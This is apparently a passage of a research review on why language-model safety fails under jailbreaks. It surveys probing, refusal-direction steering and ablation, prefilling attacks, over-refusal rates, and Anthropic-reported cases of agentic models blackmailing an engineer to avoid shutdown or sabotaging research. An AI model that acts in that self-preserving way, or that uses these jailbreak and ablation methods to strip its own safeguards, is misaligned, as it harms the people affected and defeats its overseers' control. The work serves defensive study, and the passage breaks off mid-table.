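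The most useful comparison is with a model that Chua and colleagues fine-tuned on the same requests without the signal penalties. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and, in the last column, the percentage of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model refused.

| Model and training | Rewriting | Persuasion | Nested fiction | Code | Mean | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
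| Llama, original | 47.0 | 65.5 | 24.5 | 35.0 | 43.0 | 10.9 |
| Llama, refusal examples only | 4.7 | 3.7 | 9.0 | 45.5 | 15.7 | 23.9 |
| Llama, HARC | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen, original | 74.8 | 72.8 | 63.7 | 41.7 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, refusal examples only | 15.7 | 27.5 | 9.0 | 50.5 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| Qwen, HARC | 14.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 34.0 | 13.3 | 2.6 |

Refusal examples alone accounted for much of the fall in successful attacks, but they also made the models refuse far more harmless requests. With HARC, fewer attacks succeeded and the models refused fewer harmless requests. Some other methods reduced successful attacks further than HARC but caused many more refusals of harmless requests. One cut Qwen's mean attack success rate to 1.9%, but the model then refused every harmless request in the test.

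HARC improved defence against the code attack least. Chua and colleagues explain that their method strengthens a harm signal the model already has, and code attacks produced almost none. In a larger Llama model with 70 billion weights, HARC reduced the success rate of code attacks from 68.8% to 24.2%, and that of the other three kinds of attack to below 1%. This fits the idea that failures to recognise harm need different training from failures to act on that recognition.

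The rewriting attack fits the suppression diagnosis less well. Llama showed no recognition of harm in the rewritten requests, yet HARC cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 6%, and training on refusal examples alone cut it to 4.7%. A successful repair therefore doesn't prove that the original failure was suppression. The persona attack, the best case for suppression, was not among the four behavioural tests. HARC moved the model's internal signals under that attack towards those for plain harmful requests, but the study doesn't report whether the model then refused more often. A small amount of harmful fine-tuning could also undo the repair.

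### Detect, route, generate

Political censorship is a useful comparison because a model may know a historical fact and still not state it. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) studied nine open-weight models, most of them Chinese, and divided the process into three stages. A model detects a sensitive subject, routes it to a policy such as answering, refusing or reframing, and generates a response accordingly.

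Frank's probes separated 24 politically sensitive questions from 24 matched controls with 100% accuracy at every layer tested. But in Qwen3-8B, probes also separated food from technology perfectly, and from an early layer onwards they even fit labels that Frank had shuffled at random. A linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of only 48 examples when each is a list of 4,096 numbers. The informative test was on new examples, where probes trained on shuffled labels fell to about 50% accuracy, while probes trained on five political topics correctly classified questions on a sixth 94–100% of the time at each model's best layer.

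The clearest evidence that models retain censored knowledge is that a model can answer a question in one language and refuse it in another. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English, but in Chinese it refused questions about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

Frank also ablated the political direction in four models and reports that this removed the censorship from three of them, which then answered accurately. But in human ratings of 32 responses from those three models, the number of accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17, and evasive ones fell from 6 to 4. In Qwen3-8B, 39% of the answers after ablation described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank attributes this to the model's political direction also carrying factual knowledge. An intervention can therefore damage the knowledge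 that the researcher is trying to reveal.

Tests that count refusals can also miss changes in expression. Qwen3.5-9B answered all 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, but its answers received the highest possible score for promoting the Chinese government's position. Safety training may work similarly, although the mechanisms seem to differ. In four of five models, the political direction was nearly at right angles to the direction for harmful requests.

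### From a probe to a disposition

To infer a disposition to refuse from a harm probe, we need three premises:

1. If a probe can predict harmfulness from the activations, the model represents harmfulness.
2. If the model represents harmfulness, it uses that representation.
3. If the model uses harm recognition, it has a disposition to refuse.

Premise 1 is uncertain because a probe may have learned topics or phrasing rather than harmfulness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes that scored above 98% on new requests from the collections used in training. Classifiers using simple word counts were nearly as accurate on that test. On other collections of harmful requests, the probes' accuracy fell sharply, in one case to 0%. The researchers then made the harmful requests harmless but kept their sentence structure, for example by changing a question about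 making a bomb to one about making bread. The probes still classified most of these sentences as harmful. After further rewording, the probes correctly classified 83–100% as harmless.

These probes had learned to separate harmful questions from ordinary instructions, which could often be told apart by phrasing alone. Their failure shows that they relied on this shortcut, but it doesn't rule out a better representation of harm elsewhere in the model. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) made the shortcut harder by training probes on harmful and harmless requests that both contained alarming words, such as questions about killing a person and killing a computer process. Probes on four base models reached AUCs of 0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text.

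On a different collection, the probes' advantage shrank (0.67–0.84 against 0.64), and they flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The probes seem to detect more than vocabulary, but part of what they detect is the appearance of harm. How well probes generalise also varies by model. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), a set of probes for different types of harm worked well in the middle layers of a Llama model when tested on new harmful requests, but much less well on a Qwen model.

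Premise 2 fails if the information is present but the model doesn't use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying neural networks, notes that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes an image model that counts objects. Probes could read the count from certain activations in the final layer, but changing those activations had no effect on the model's answer. Changing certain activations in the middle layers did affect it, although probes could recover little from them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that, in language models, ablating features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output far more than ablating features that only the probe relied on.

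Reblitz-Richardson tested what information OLMo-3-7B relies on when it refuses, by copying parts of the activations from one request to a closely matched one. As the copied part covered more of the directions that represent moral content, its share of the full effect on the model's moral judgement rose from 5% to 66%, while its share of the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model depends on a narrow harm signal and very little on the broader moral content. If so, a probe could detect moral wrongness perfectly and still reveal little about why the model refuses. However, the test used only 42 pairs, and the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal included zero. The pattern also did not appear in Llama-3.1-8B, where the shares were 79% for judgement and 85% for refusal.

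Premise 3 is the weakest, because models learn to recognise harm before safety training begins. Tsatsos trained probes on base models and applied them unchanged to the chat models built from those base models, and AUC changed by only −0.006 to +0.027. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3 through its training and found that the directions for moral content had almost reached their final pretrained form before safety training, which then rotated them once. The refusal direction in the finished chat model had only a weak counterpart in the base model, with a cosine similarity of 0.155, where 1 means the same direction. Harm recognition in a jailbroken model may therefore come from pretraining alone. Zhao and colleagues studied only models already trained to follow instructions, so their results don't show what safety training added.

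A model can also use its recognition of harm for purposes other than refusal, such as answering a question about danger or adding a warning to a harmful answer. Frank describes a similar gap between detection and refusal in Yi-1.5-9B, which represents political sensitivity but refused none of the political questions in English. Frank left Yi out of the main results because of data quality problems, so the example is only suggestive.

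### What a probe result licenses

If a probe detects harm in new collections of requests and clearly beats a classifier given only the text, that is evidence that the model has information about the harm, and against the explanation that it failed because it could not recognise it. If steering or copying activations also changes the model's behaviour, the model probably uses that information. But a disposition to refuse could still be missing. To support suppression, researchers also need to show that recognition leads to refusal on plain requests, that the attack weakens this link, and that a control model without safety training has no such link. The evidence from the persona attack in HARC meets part of this standard, but the study had no such control model.

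A negative result has more possible explanations. The model may not represent the harm, or the probe may be too simple, trained on the wrong examples or applied in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues tested neighbouring tokens and found the expected grouping by harmfulness only at the last token of the request, so a probe one token away could have missed it. A fixed threshold can also mislead. When Tsatsos set one to catch 90% of the harmful requests in one collection, it caught only 19–34% of those in another.

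The negative result is more convincing if the same probe detects the plain versions of the requests and probes at other layers also fail on the disguised ones. For Llama, the harm signal under code attacks stayed near zero at every layer after the model had read the prompt. The model therefore probably failed to recognise the harm at that point, but this does not show whether training never covered such inputs or the code format masked something the model had learned. A moderate harm signal appeared once the model began to answer, which suggests that it could recognise at least some of the same content without the disguise.

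## Restoring refusal by changing a model's internal activity

A probe can show that a jailbroken model still has information about harm, but not that the model would otherwise use that information to refuse. Researchers check this with a restoration test, which uses steering or ablation to try to bring refusal back. If a small internal change succeeds, the model's means of refusing was probably intact but suppressed. Researchers apply the same reasoning when they try to steer models out of misaligned personas or revive knowledge after unlearning, but refusal is the simplest case.

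### Reading and intervening

A probe can't show whether a pattern of activations causes refusal or merely accompanies it. Researchers can test this by changing only that pattern while keeping the request and the weights the same. If the model then refuses, the pattern must have some effect on refusal.

Many of these experiments use a refusal direction in the model's activation space. Refused and answered requests differ along this direction, and it affects whether the model refuses. The idea comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, who found in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) that one such direction could control refusal in a range of chat models. Later work has identified several distinct directions with similar effects, as Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025).

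Ablating a component supports different conclusions from activating it. If a model stops refusing when researchers ablate a component, its refusals depended on that component. But switching the component back on may not restore refusal in a jailbroken model, because the jailbreak may have disrupted other things too.

The size of the change matters as well. Suppose a toy model refuses whenever an activation's projection onto the refusal direction is above 1, and a researcher adds the same amount to every request:

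| Request | No steering | Add 0.5 | Add 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 2.0, refuses | 2.5, refuses | 5.0, refuses |
| Same request with a jailbreak | 0.7, answers | 1.2, refuses | 3.7, refuses |
| Harmless request | 0.2, answers | 0.7, answers | 3.2, refuses |

The small push restores refusal only for harmful requests. Every request gets the same push, so the push contains no information about which ones are harmful, and the model must be distinguishing them. The large push makes the model refuse everything, and it would do the same to a model that couldn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If the jailbreak had lowered the score to 0.2, no push would have separated the disguised request from the harmless one.

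### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for suppressed refusal in reasoning models, some of which often answer harmful requests. They first trained a logistic regression probe on activations from a model's last layer, at the last token before the answer. The probe's output, the refusal score, estimates the probability that the model will refuse. The probe was over 95% accurate on new examples of the same kind.

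They then applied the probe at every token. In the poorly aligned models, the score rose as the model read and reasoned about a harmful request, and levelled off about as high as in better-aligned models from the same families. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that marks the end of the reasoning. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that did well on safety tests had little or no cliff, and cutting a model's reasoning short made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

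The closing tokens are nearly the same every time, so whatever lowers the score there must come from earlier in the text, through the attention heads. Yin and colleagues calculated each head's individual contribution to the residual stream at the cliff and scored it with the probe. Most heads made little difference, but a few strongly lowered the refusal score. When they ablated about 3% of the heads, attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time.

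This is a striking result for such a small change, but the researchers didn't compare it with ablating a random 3% of heads or check whether the altered models still answered harmless requests. They also avoided ablating more heads when generating answers, because that could make the text incoherent. Their success rate counts only harmful outputs, so a model that produced nonsense would have been scored as safe.

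Yin and colleagues also tried a lasting repair. They reasoned that if a model already moves towards refusing and loses that tendency only at the end, a few well-chosen training examples should be enough. They scored each example by the size of its cliff, which is the highest refusal score during the reasoning minus the final one. An example that falls from 0.9 to 0.2 scores 0.7. They fine-tuned on the 700 highest-scoring examples out of about 40,000, or roughly 1.7% (the figure in the paper's abstract and results, though its introduction gives 1.3%). The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against two models that had learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1.

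| Training examples | Plain requests, 8B model | Plain requests, 7B model | Disguised requests, 8B model | Disguised requests, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 31.2 | 19.0 | 38.0 |
| All, about 40,000 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 5,616 chosen by an AI judge | 4.0 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| 700 with the largest cliffs | 5.0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

Training on the 700 examples achieved most of the safety improvement of training on the full set, and it reduced accuracy on a general knowledge and reasoning test slightly less. But the baselines did not include 700 examples chosen at random, so using the cliff to select examples may have contributed little. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the same two models after training with another method, STAR-1, which uses 1,000 examples and no cliff measurements. Attacks with plain harmful requests then succeeded less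 than 1% of the time, but over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 25.2% in the 8B model and from 13.2% to 41.6% in the 7B model. Yin and colleagues did not measure over-refusal for their own repair.

### Intention or topic?

Yin and colleagues interpret the probe's high score during reasoning as an intention to refuse, which the model later suppresses. But the score may instead reflect harm recognition, which a model can have without any tendency to refuse. All the refused examples in the probe's training data were harmful requests and all the answered ones were harmless, so a probe that detected only harmful topics would have been just as accurate.

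The drop is harder to explain this way. The researchers trained the probe on activations from the end of the reasoning. At that point, harmful requests scored high if the model refused them and low if it went on to answer them, even though the topics of the answered requests were no less harmful. The final score therefore seems to track something closer to the decision. The earlier scores are less trustworthy because the probe wasn't trained on activations from the middle of the reasoning. Training a better probe would require harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused, like those Zhao and colleagues used to separate the two signals.

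The refusal labels are another weakness, because Yin and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if a phrase such as "I'm sorry" appeared near its beginning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found phrase matching less reliable for reasoning models than for ordinary chat models.

Yang and colleagues place the failure at the beginning of the reasoning, whereas Yin and colleagues found their cliff at the end. Yang and colleagues computed refusal vectors from ordinary chat models and applied them to reasoning models from the same families. While the reasoning models read a harmful request, their refusal signals partly matched those of the chat models, but the signal collapsed at the first token they generated.

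The two teams measured different things, so both could be right. If the refusal signal collapses at the start and the other score stays high until the end, the simplest explanation is that the model still detects harm after it has stopped moving towards refusal. But the 8B model's refusal signal also dropped noticeably on harmless requests, so some of the collapse may have more to do with the model starting to reason than with safety.

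Yang and colleagues then added the refusal vectors at the first token, which cut the rate of successful attacks from 37.4% to 7.4% in the 8B model and from 49.2% to 15.0% in the 7B model. Making the model begin its reasoning with the word "Safety" worked about as well, lowering the rates to 4.5% and 20.1%. One word can hardly teach a model which requests are harmful or how to decline them, so these models must already have had most of what they needed to refuse. The result is weaker evidence about the vectors themselves, since an ordinary word had a similar effect.

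Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that the first sentence of the 8B model's reasoning often determined whether it refused. They studied requests that the model refused or answered depending on its reasoning, and had it continue that reasoning from different points. Two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, where 0 is a refusal and 1 is full compliance. On such requests, the model doesn't seem to have a steady tendency to refuse that disappears only at the last moment.

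It is also unclear how strongly these models tended to refuse to begin with. DeepSeek gave the original R1 dedicated safety training, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found no record of any for the smaller models, which learned from about 800,000 of R1's outputs. The smaller models may have learned to refuse by imitating R1, or kept some tendency to refuse from earlier training.

### Safety features that stay silent

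*Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) points out that researchers mostly study the active parts of a model, even though about 99% of its features are inactive on any given prompt. A feature is one unit in a transcoder, a separate network that imitates one of the model's feed-forward layers using thousands of units. Ideally, each unit responds to a single recognisable concept.

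A safety feature can be inactive because nothing in the input activates it, or because other active features suppress it when the input would otherwise activate it. A probe that reads only the feature's activation can't distinguish these cases, since the activation is zero in both. The second case is literally suppression, while the first, if it occurs for some kinds of harmful request, may mean that the disposition is missing for those requests.

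To find suppressed features, Swain and Dutta multiply three quantities:

score = drive × suppression × criticality

Drive measures how strongly the input pushes the feature to activate. Suppression measures how strongly other features oppose it, and is calculated by multiplying the strength of each opposing connection by the opposing feature's activation and adding the results. For example, if two features have opposing connections of strength 0.5 and 0.2 and activations of 4 and 5, suppression is 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3. Criticality is the share of refusals that turn into harmful answers when researchers set the feature's activation to zero.

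Before multiplying, Swain and Dutta convert drive and suppression into standard deviations above or below the average for the model's confirmed safety features. Four invented features show how the score behaves:

| Feature | Drive | Suppression | Criticality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly driven, held down and important | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Strongly driven and held down, but unimportant | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
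| Strongly driven, with little holding it down | 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.50 | −0.75 |
| Weakly driven, with little holding it down | −1.5 | −2.0 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

The last row shows a flaw in the formula. Two negative numbers have a positive product, so a feature with unusually little drive and suppression gets the same score as one with a lot of both. Swain and Dutta's own results contradict their claim that the score is high only when all three quantities are high. One feature in the Gemma-3-4B model has a drive of −0.719, a suppression of −0.684 and a criticality of 0.717, which gives it a score of 0.353 and puts it in the model's top ten. In three of the five models, 17 of the 30 top-ranked features have two negative terms. The separate measurements are therefore more informative than the combined score.

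For each model, the researchers picked 50 features that were more active on refused requests than on benign ones, then ablated them one at a time. Between 78% and 100% of these features reversed at least one refusal, but this threshold was easy to meet because each feature was tested up to 100 times. The strongest feature reversed 82.5% of the refusals it was tested on.

They next used an automated attack to rewrite refused requests until the model answered, and compared each feature before and after the rewrite in four of the five models. In the three models with instruction training, suppression of the highest-scoring features rose to two to four times its previous level, and their activation fell by up to 80%. Of the 30 features compared in those models, 20 became less active, and suppression had risen for 19 of these. In the fourth model, Gemma-2-2B, suppression rose for all ten features,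 but only three showed a clear loss of activation on the prompt.

A rewritten request differs from the original in many ways, so Swain and Dutta also amplified the suppressing features directly, without changing the request. At the strongest setting, the safety feature's activation fell by 42% on average, and 29% of refusals turned into harmful answers. Amplifying random features from the same layers lowered activation by 6% and reversed 5% of refusals. The larger effect is therefore unlikely to come merely from disturbing the model, which is good evidence that suppressing a safety feature can cause compliance.

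Restoring refusal was much harder. On jailbroken requests in Gemma-2-2B, the researchers set one safety feature at a time back to its level on the original, refused request. The model refused again in only 27 of 182 cases (14.8%). Weakening the suppressing features rarely worked either. Weakening the feature with the highest criticality restored refusal in 10% of its cases, the second highest in none, and the lowest in 30%. The study therefore mainly shows that suppressing safety features can prevent refusal, not that releasing them restores it.

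To explain the asymmetry, Swain and Dutta propose that refusal depends on many features at once, so losing one can stop it but restoring one is not enough to bring it back. This is plausible, but no one has tested it by reactivating several features together. The jailbreaks could also be disrupting something that no combination of these features would repair.

Two of the five models, including Gemma-2-2B, were base models with no safety training. The ablation test still confirmed 94% and 100% of their candidate features, proportions at least as high as in two of the other three models. Base models can refuse in odd ways, and according to the study, Gemma-2-2B often refuses by deflecting or repeating the request. Even so, if a base model has features that its refusals depend on, finding such features in a chat model doesn't show that safety training put them there.

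### Does restored refusal reveal a disposition?

Restoring refusal with a small change does not by itself prove that the model had a suppressed tendency to refuse. A steering vector has a few thousand numbers, far too few to describe every kind of harmful request and a suitable way to decline each one, so the model must supply most of that. But it might have learned in pretraining to recognise harm and to write refusals, without learning to respond to one with the other. In that case, steering would add the missing connection.

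The obvious check is to steer a model that has never had safety training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested three base models in a simple chat format. Without steering, these refused 48% of harmful requests on average and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for the corresponding chat models. Adding a refusal direction raised the base models' refusal rate on harmful requests to over 88%, which closed at least 40 of the 52 points between their original rate and 100%, or 77% of that gap. By that measure, a safety-trained model that went from 48% to 88% under the same steering would have improved no more than models without safety training.

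Some commenters on the study doubted that all three were true base models. The developers of Gemma 2 had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and newer models may have been trained on ChatGPT's refusals from the web. LLaMA 1, whose web data predate ChatGPT, still refused about half the harmful requests, though when steered with its own direction it often answered that it did not understand or was not capable. An older model, Pythia, refused 13%. If pretraining data contain an assistant's refusals, a model that was never safety-trained may still have learned to refuse from them.

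Steering can also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, added a refusal direction to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 1% to 59%. The direction came from the base model itself, so the rise was not caused by using a direction from a chat model. Part of the reason is that researchers often use a selection procedure that keeps only directions that can make a model refuse harmless requests, as *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) describes.

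O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the drawbacks more fully. They found a feature linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training, and amplified it on every input. The difference is in percentage points, and all other figures are percentages.

| | No steering | Moderate steering | Strong steering |
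|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 58 | 91 | 96 |
| Harmless requests refused | 6 | 41 | 68 |
| Difference | 52 | 50 | 28 |
| General knowledge questions correct | 69 | 59 | 36 |
| School mathematics problems correct | 83 | 70 | 36 |

Steering didn't widen the gap between how often the model refused harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. Moderate steering made it refuse more of both, and strong steering made it worse at telling them apart. The large push in the toy example had the same effect. The results are therefore poor evidence that steering released a suppressed disposition to refuse, though the first row alone might suggest it did.

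The steered model lost accuracy because it gave more wrong answers, not because it refused to answer. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the knowledge and mathematics tests. On the multiple-choice questions, the model chose option C far too often. Amplifying an unrelated feature, which made the model bring up philosophy, did similar or greater damage, so the damage seems to come from forcing any feature to an unnatural level. Steering Llama 3.1 8B had similar side effects. Its refusals of harmless requests rose from 3% to 12% on one test and from 8% to 61% on another. Its accuracy fell from 68% to 59% on general knowledge and from 79% to 61% on school mathematics.

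Steering can still help build safer models. *SafeSteer* (2026) describes a steered "teacher" model that refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, and a student model that learned safety from it without becoming over-cautious. But the student's success depended on training, so we can't infer from it whether the original model had a suppressed disposition.

### Which controls the studies ran

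A restoration test needs harmless requests, a control model without safety training, and random changes of the same size as the change being tested. The random changes show whether the effect is specific to the chosen direction or component. The table lists the controls each study reported for its attempt to restore or increase refusal.

| Study and intervention | Random or unrelated change | Harmless requests | Model without safety training |
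|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, ablating attention heads | None | None | None |
| Swain and Dutta, reactivating one feature | Only when preventing refusal | None | Tested a base model, but no chat model for comparison |
| Yang and colleagues, adding refusal vectors | None | Only for a later method | None |
| O'Brien and colleagues, amplifying one feature | An unrelated feature, to measure loss of accuracy | Yes | None |
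| Kissane and colleagues, adding a direction | None | Yes | Yes |
| Du and colleagues, adding a direction | None | Yes | Yes |

No study ran all three. The two that come closest to claiming suppression, by Yin and colleagues and by Swain and Dutta, did the least to rule out the alternatives in their restoration experiments. Yang and colleagues did measure over-refusal for their later method, which puts a specially trained token at the start of the reasoning. Over-refusal rose from 5.2% to 11.6% in the 8B model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the 7B model, so some of the restored safety probably came from general caution.

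The results of Du and colleagues also show that testing a model with another model's refusal direction can give misleading results. The base model's direction made the Llama chat model refuse only 8% of harmless requests, whereas the chat model's own direction made it refuse all of them. Further training can cause the same problem between two versions of one chat model, because it can rotate the direction. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) therefore recomputed the refusal direction after each kind of training before judging whether steering still worked. The original direction kept its effect after most kinds of training. After one kind, both the original and recomputed directions had less effect, which is better evidence of a real change than a weaker effect from the original direction alone.

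## Inputs that safety training never covered

A restoration test checks for a tendency to refuse that the model already has. Many failures may instead occur because training never covered the situation the model is in. Much safety training has consisted of short exchanges in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant immediately refuses. The same model may later have to stop halfway through an answer, reply in a language with few training examples, or decide what to do with access to a company's email. If training never produced safe behaviour in those situations, a restoration test will not find it inside the model.

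### The first few tokens

The best-known gap of this kind is in the later tokens of the model's own response. Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained models with their base models at each position in a response and found that training had mostly changed the predictions for the first few tokens. This pattern, known as shallow alignment, would explain why prefilling attacks work. In these attacks, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer, and the model, already past the point where it would have refused, continues it much as a base model would.

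A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one position in the response is

Σ π_aligned(v) · log(π_aligned(v) / π_base(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and π is the probability that each model gives it. The result is 0 if the two models agree completely. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights responding to harmful requests, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, report a divergence of about 1.8 at the start of the response and about 0.5 later on. Suppose there were only two possible tokens and the base model gave one of them a 10% chance. A divergence of 1.8 would then mean that the safety-trained model gave that token about 90%, and 0.5 would mean about 50%. So the later predictions are closer to the base model's, but far from unchanged.

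Bach and colleagues trace the pattern to training, which reduces a loss. The loss is the sum of −log P over every token of the good response, where P is the probability the model gave that token after reading everything before it. The gradient of the loss determines how far each weight moves. Bach and colleagues argue that early tokens produce stronger gradients for two reasons. The signal from a late token passes through attention over a long context, which dilutes it. Early tokens are also part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights that handle them receive contributions from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes only to its own. Errors then build up, because a response that starts badly reaches positions where the model received too little training to correct it.

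This is plausible, but every token's term counts equally in the sum and the same weights handle all positions, so it isn't obvious that training must affect late tokens less. The main evidence also comes from the predictions of finished models, not from gradients recorded during training. A simpler explanation is that even a base model predicts that a refusal will continue after the words "I'm sorry, but I can't", so it has little to learn from the rest of the sentence. The problem would then be missing examples, since training data full of immediate refusals would contain hardly any answers that begin harmfully and then stop.

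### Base-favoured tokens

To find the undertrained places, Bach and colleagues look for base-favoured tokens, meaning those that the base model considers more likely than the safety-trained model does. For a request x and the response so far, y, the set at position t is

B_t = {v : π_base(v | x, y) > π_aligned(v | x, y)}

They counted these tokens as the models responded to harmful requests with a forced opening and to ordinary harmless instructions:

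| Position in the response | Harmful requests | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First three tokens | 45 | 30 |
| From about the fifteenth token | 35 | 25 |

Bach and colleagues conclude that alignment is less complete when the content is harmful, but the base-favoured tokens are weak evidence for this. These are tokens that became less likely, which is a sign that training had some effect there. A token that training had left alone would have the same probability in both models and would not be in the set. Any two models whose probabilities differ will have some base-favoured tokens, because each model's probabilities must add up to 1. If the tokens did mark undertrained places, there should be more of them late in the response, but the count on harmful requests falls from 45 to 35.

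The comparison between harmful and harmless contexts is also uneven, because only the harmful requests came with a forced opening. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, came from a later release than the safety-trained one, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The most frequent base-favoured tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. Bach and colleagues take this to mean that safety training shifts a model's general style, but incompletely. But ordinary training in how an assistant writes could produce the same list.

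### Amplifying what training changed

The more interesting evidence comes from an experiment in which Bach and colleagues corrected the model's predictions as it wrote. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. For every base-favoured token, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the safety-trained model's logit:

penalty = α × (base logit − aligned logit)

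Here α sets the strength. A toy case with two possible tokens, one that continues a harmful answer and one that breaks it off, shows the effect when α is 2:

| | Logit for continuing | Logit for breaking off | Chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 98% |
| Safety-trained model | 3 | 2 | 73% |
| Safety-trained model, corrected | 1 | 2 | 27% |

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the correction cut the success rate of a prefilling attack from 47.5% to 0.2%. Bach and colleagues take this as confirmation that tokens favoured by the base model cause the vulnerability, and that the correction completes what training left unfinished.

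The result fits suppression at least as well. The correction can only enlarge an existing difference between the two models' logits, so if safety training had changed nothing at these positions, the penalty would be zero for any value of α. Since the correction nearly always stopped the attack, safety training must already have shifted the model away from the harmful continuation, but something stronger, probably the influence of the preceding text, outweighed that shift. The numbers are compatible with a weakly learned disposition or a suppressed one, but not with one that is completely missing.

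But the experiment has the usual weaknesses of a restoration test. A model trained to follow instructions without any safety examples would also differ from its base model, and enlarging that difference might make it break off too. Scores on eight of nine standard tests moved by 1.2 points or less, and the ninth, on recognising toxic statements, fell from 53.3 to 48.6. These tests don't measure how often the corrected model refuses harmless requests. The attack was also mild, supplying only a very short opening. With longer openings, attacks on the same model succeeded 90.1% of the time.

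Bach and colleagues used the longer openings to test a lasting repair. They trained models on 330 harmful requests and responses, penalising the 100 most base-favoured tokens at each point. They also trained the models to imitate a "teacher" whose logits were 1.2 times the safety-trained model's minus 0.2 times the base model's, which again enlarges the difference between the two. In the toy case, this teacher would continue the harmful answer 60% of the time instead of 73%. Attack success fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen-3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In the older Llama-2-7B, it fell from 23.0% to 0.5%. A remedy Qi and colleagues proposed a year earlier reduced attack success to 0.8% on that model without using base-favoured tokens, so the repair's success is weak evidence for the theory behind it.

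Before the repair, Qwen-3-8B gave harmful answers to 369 of 384 attacks. In 136 of those answers it explicitly deliberated about safety, usually after it had already written something harmful. Chua and colleagues found a similar pattern inside Llama, where the signals for harm and refusal both returned once the model was writing the harmful answer. So models can often recognise harm at later positions in an answer, but they don't reliably stop when they do. Training on immediate refusals would give them little occasion to learn to stop partway through. This is the best reason to think that the failure is partly a gap in learning, even though the decoding experiment shows that learning isn't entirely absent.

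### From chat to tools

It is easier to show that safety training missed a whole type of situation, because developers know what they trained on. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, working as agents with access to email and other tools, sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines three possible causes of this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have spread from training for other abilities, or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

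The researchers concluded that this gap in safety training was largely responsible for the misbehaviour. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was chat without tools, which was enough when people mainly used the models for chat. The model apparently treated a scenario full of secrets and threats as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories often do. When the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about well-behaved AIs, followed by generic chat examples, it misbehaved significantly less, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Further reinforcement learning continued to improve behaviour in the dilemmas, which counts against the first two explanations.

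The most direct evidence here that training coverage matters comes from another experiment, which changed only the form of the training inputs. The researchers took existing chat exercises, kept the users' harmful requests, and added longer, more varied instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Claude's behaviour in the agent dilemmas improved somewhat faster during training. The requests were the same and the model still didn't act as an agent in the exercises, so the improvement came from the wider range of settings.

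### Why the obvious repair did so little

If the model misbehaved only because its training had skipped such dilemmas, adding them should solve the problem. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4. They generated scenarios much like the test, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the unethical option, and trained it on those. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

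| Added training | Approximate tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, safe actions | 30 million | 15% |
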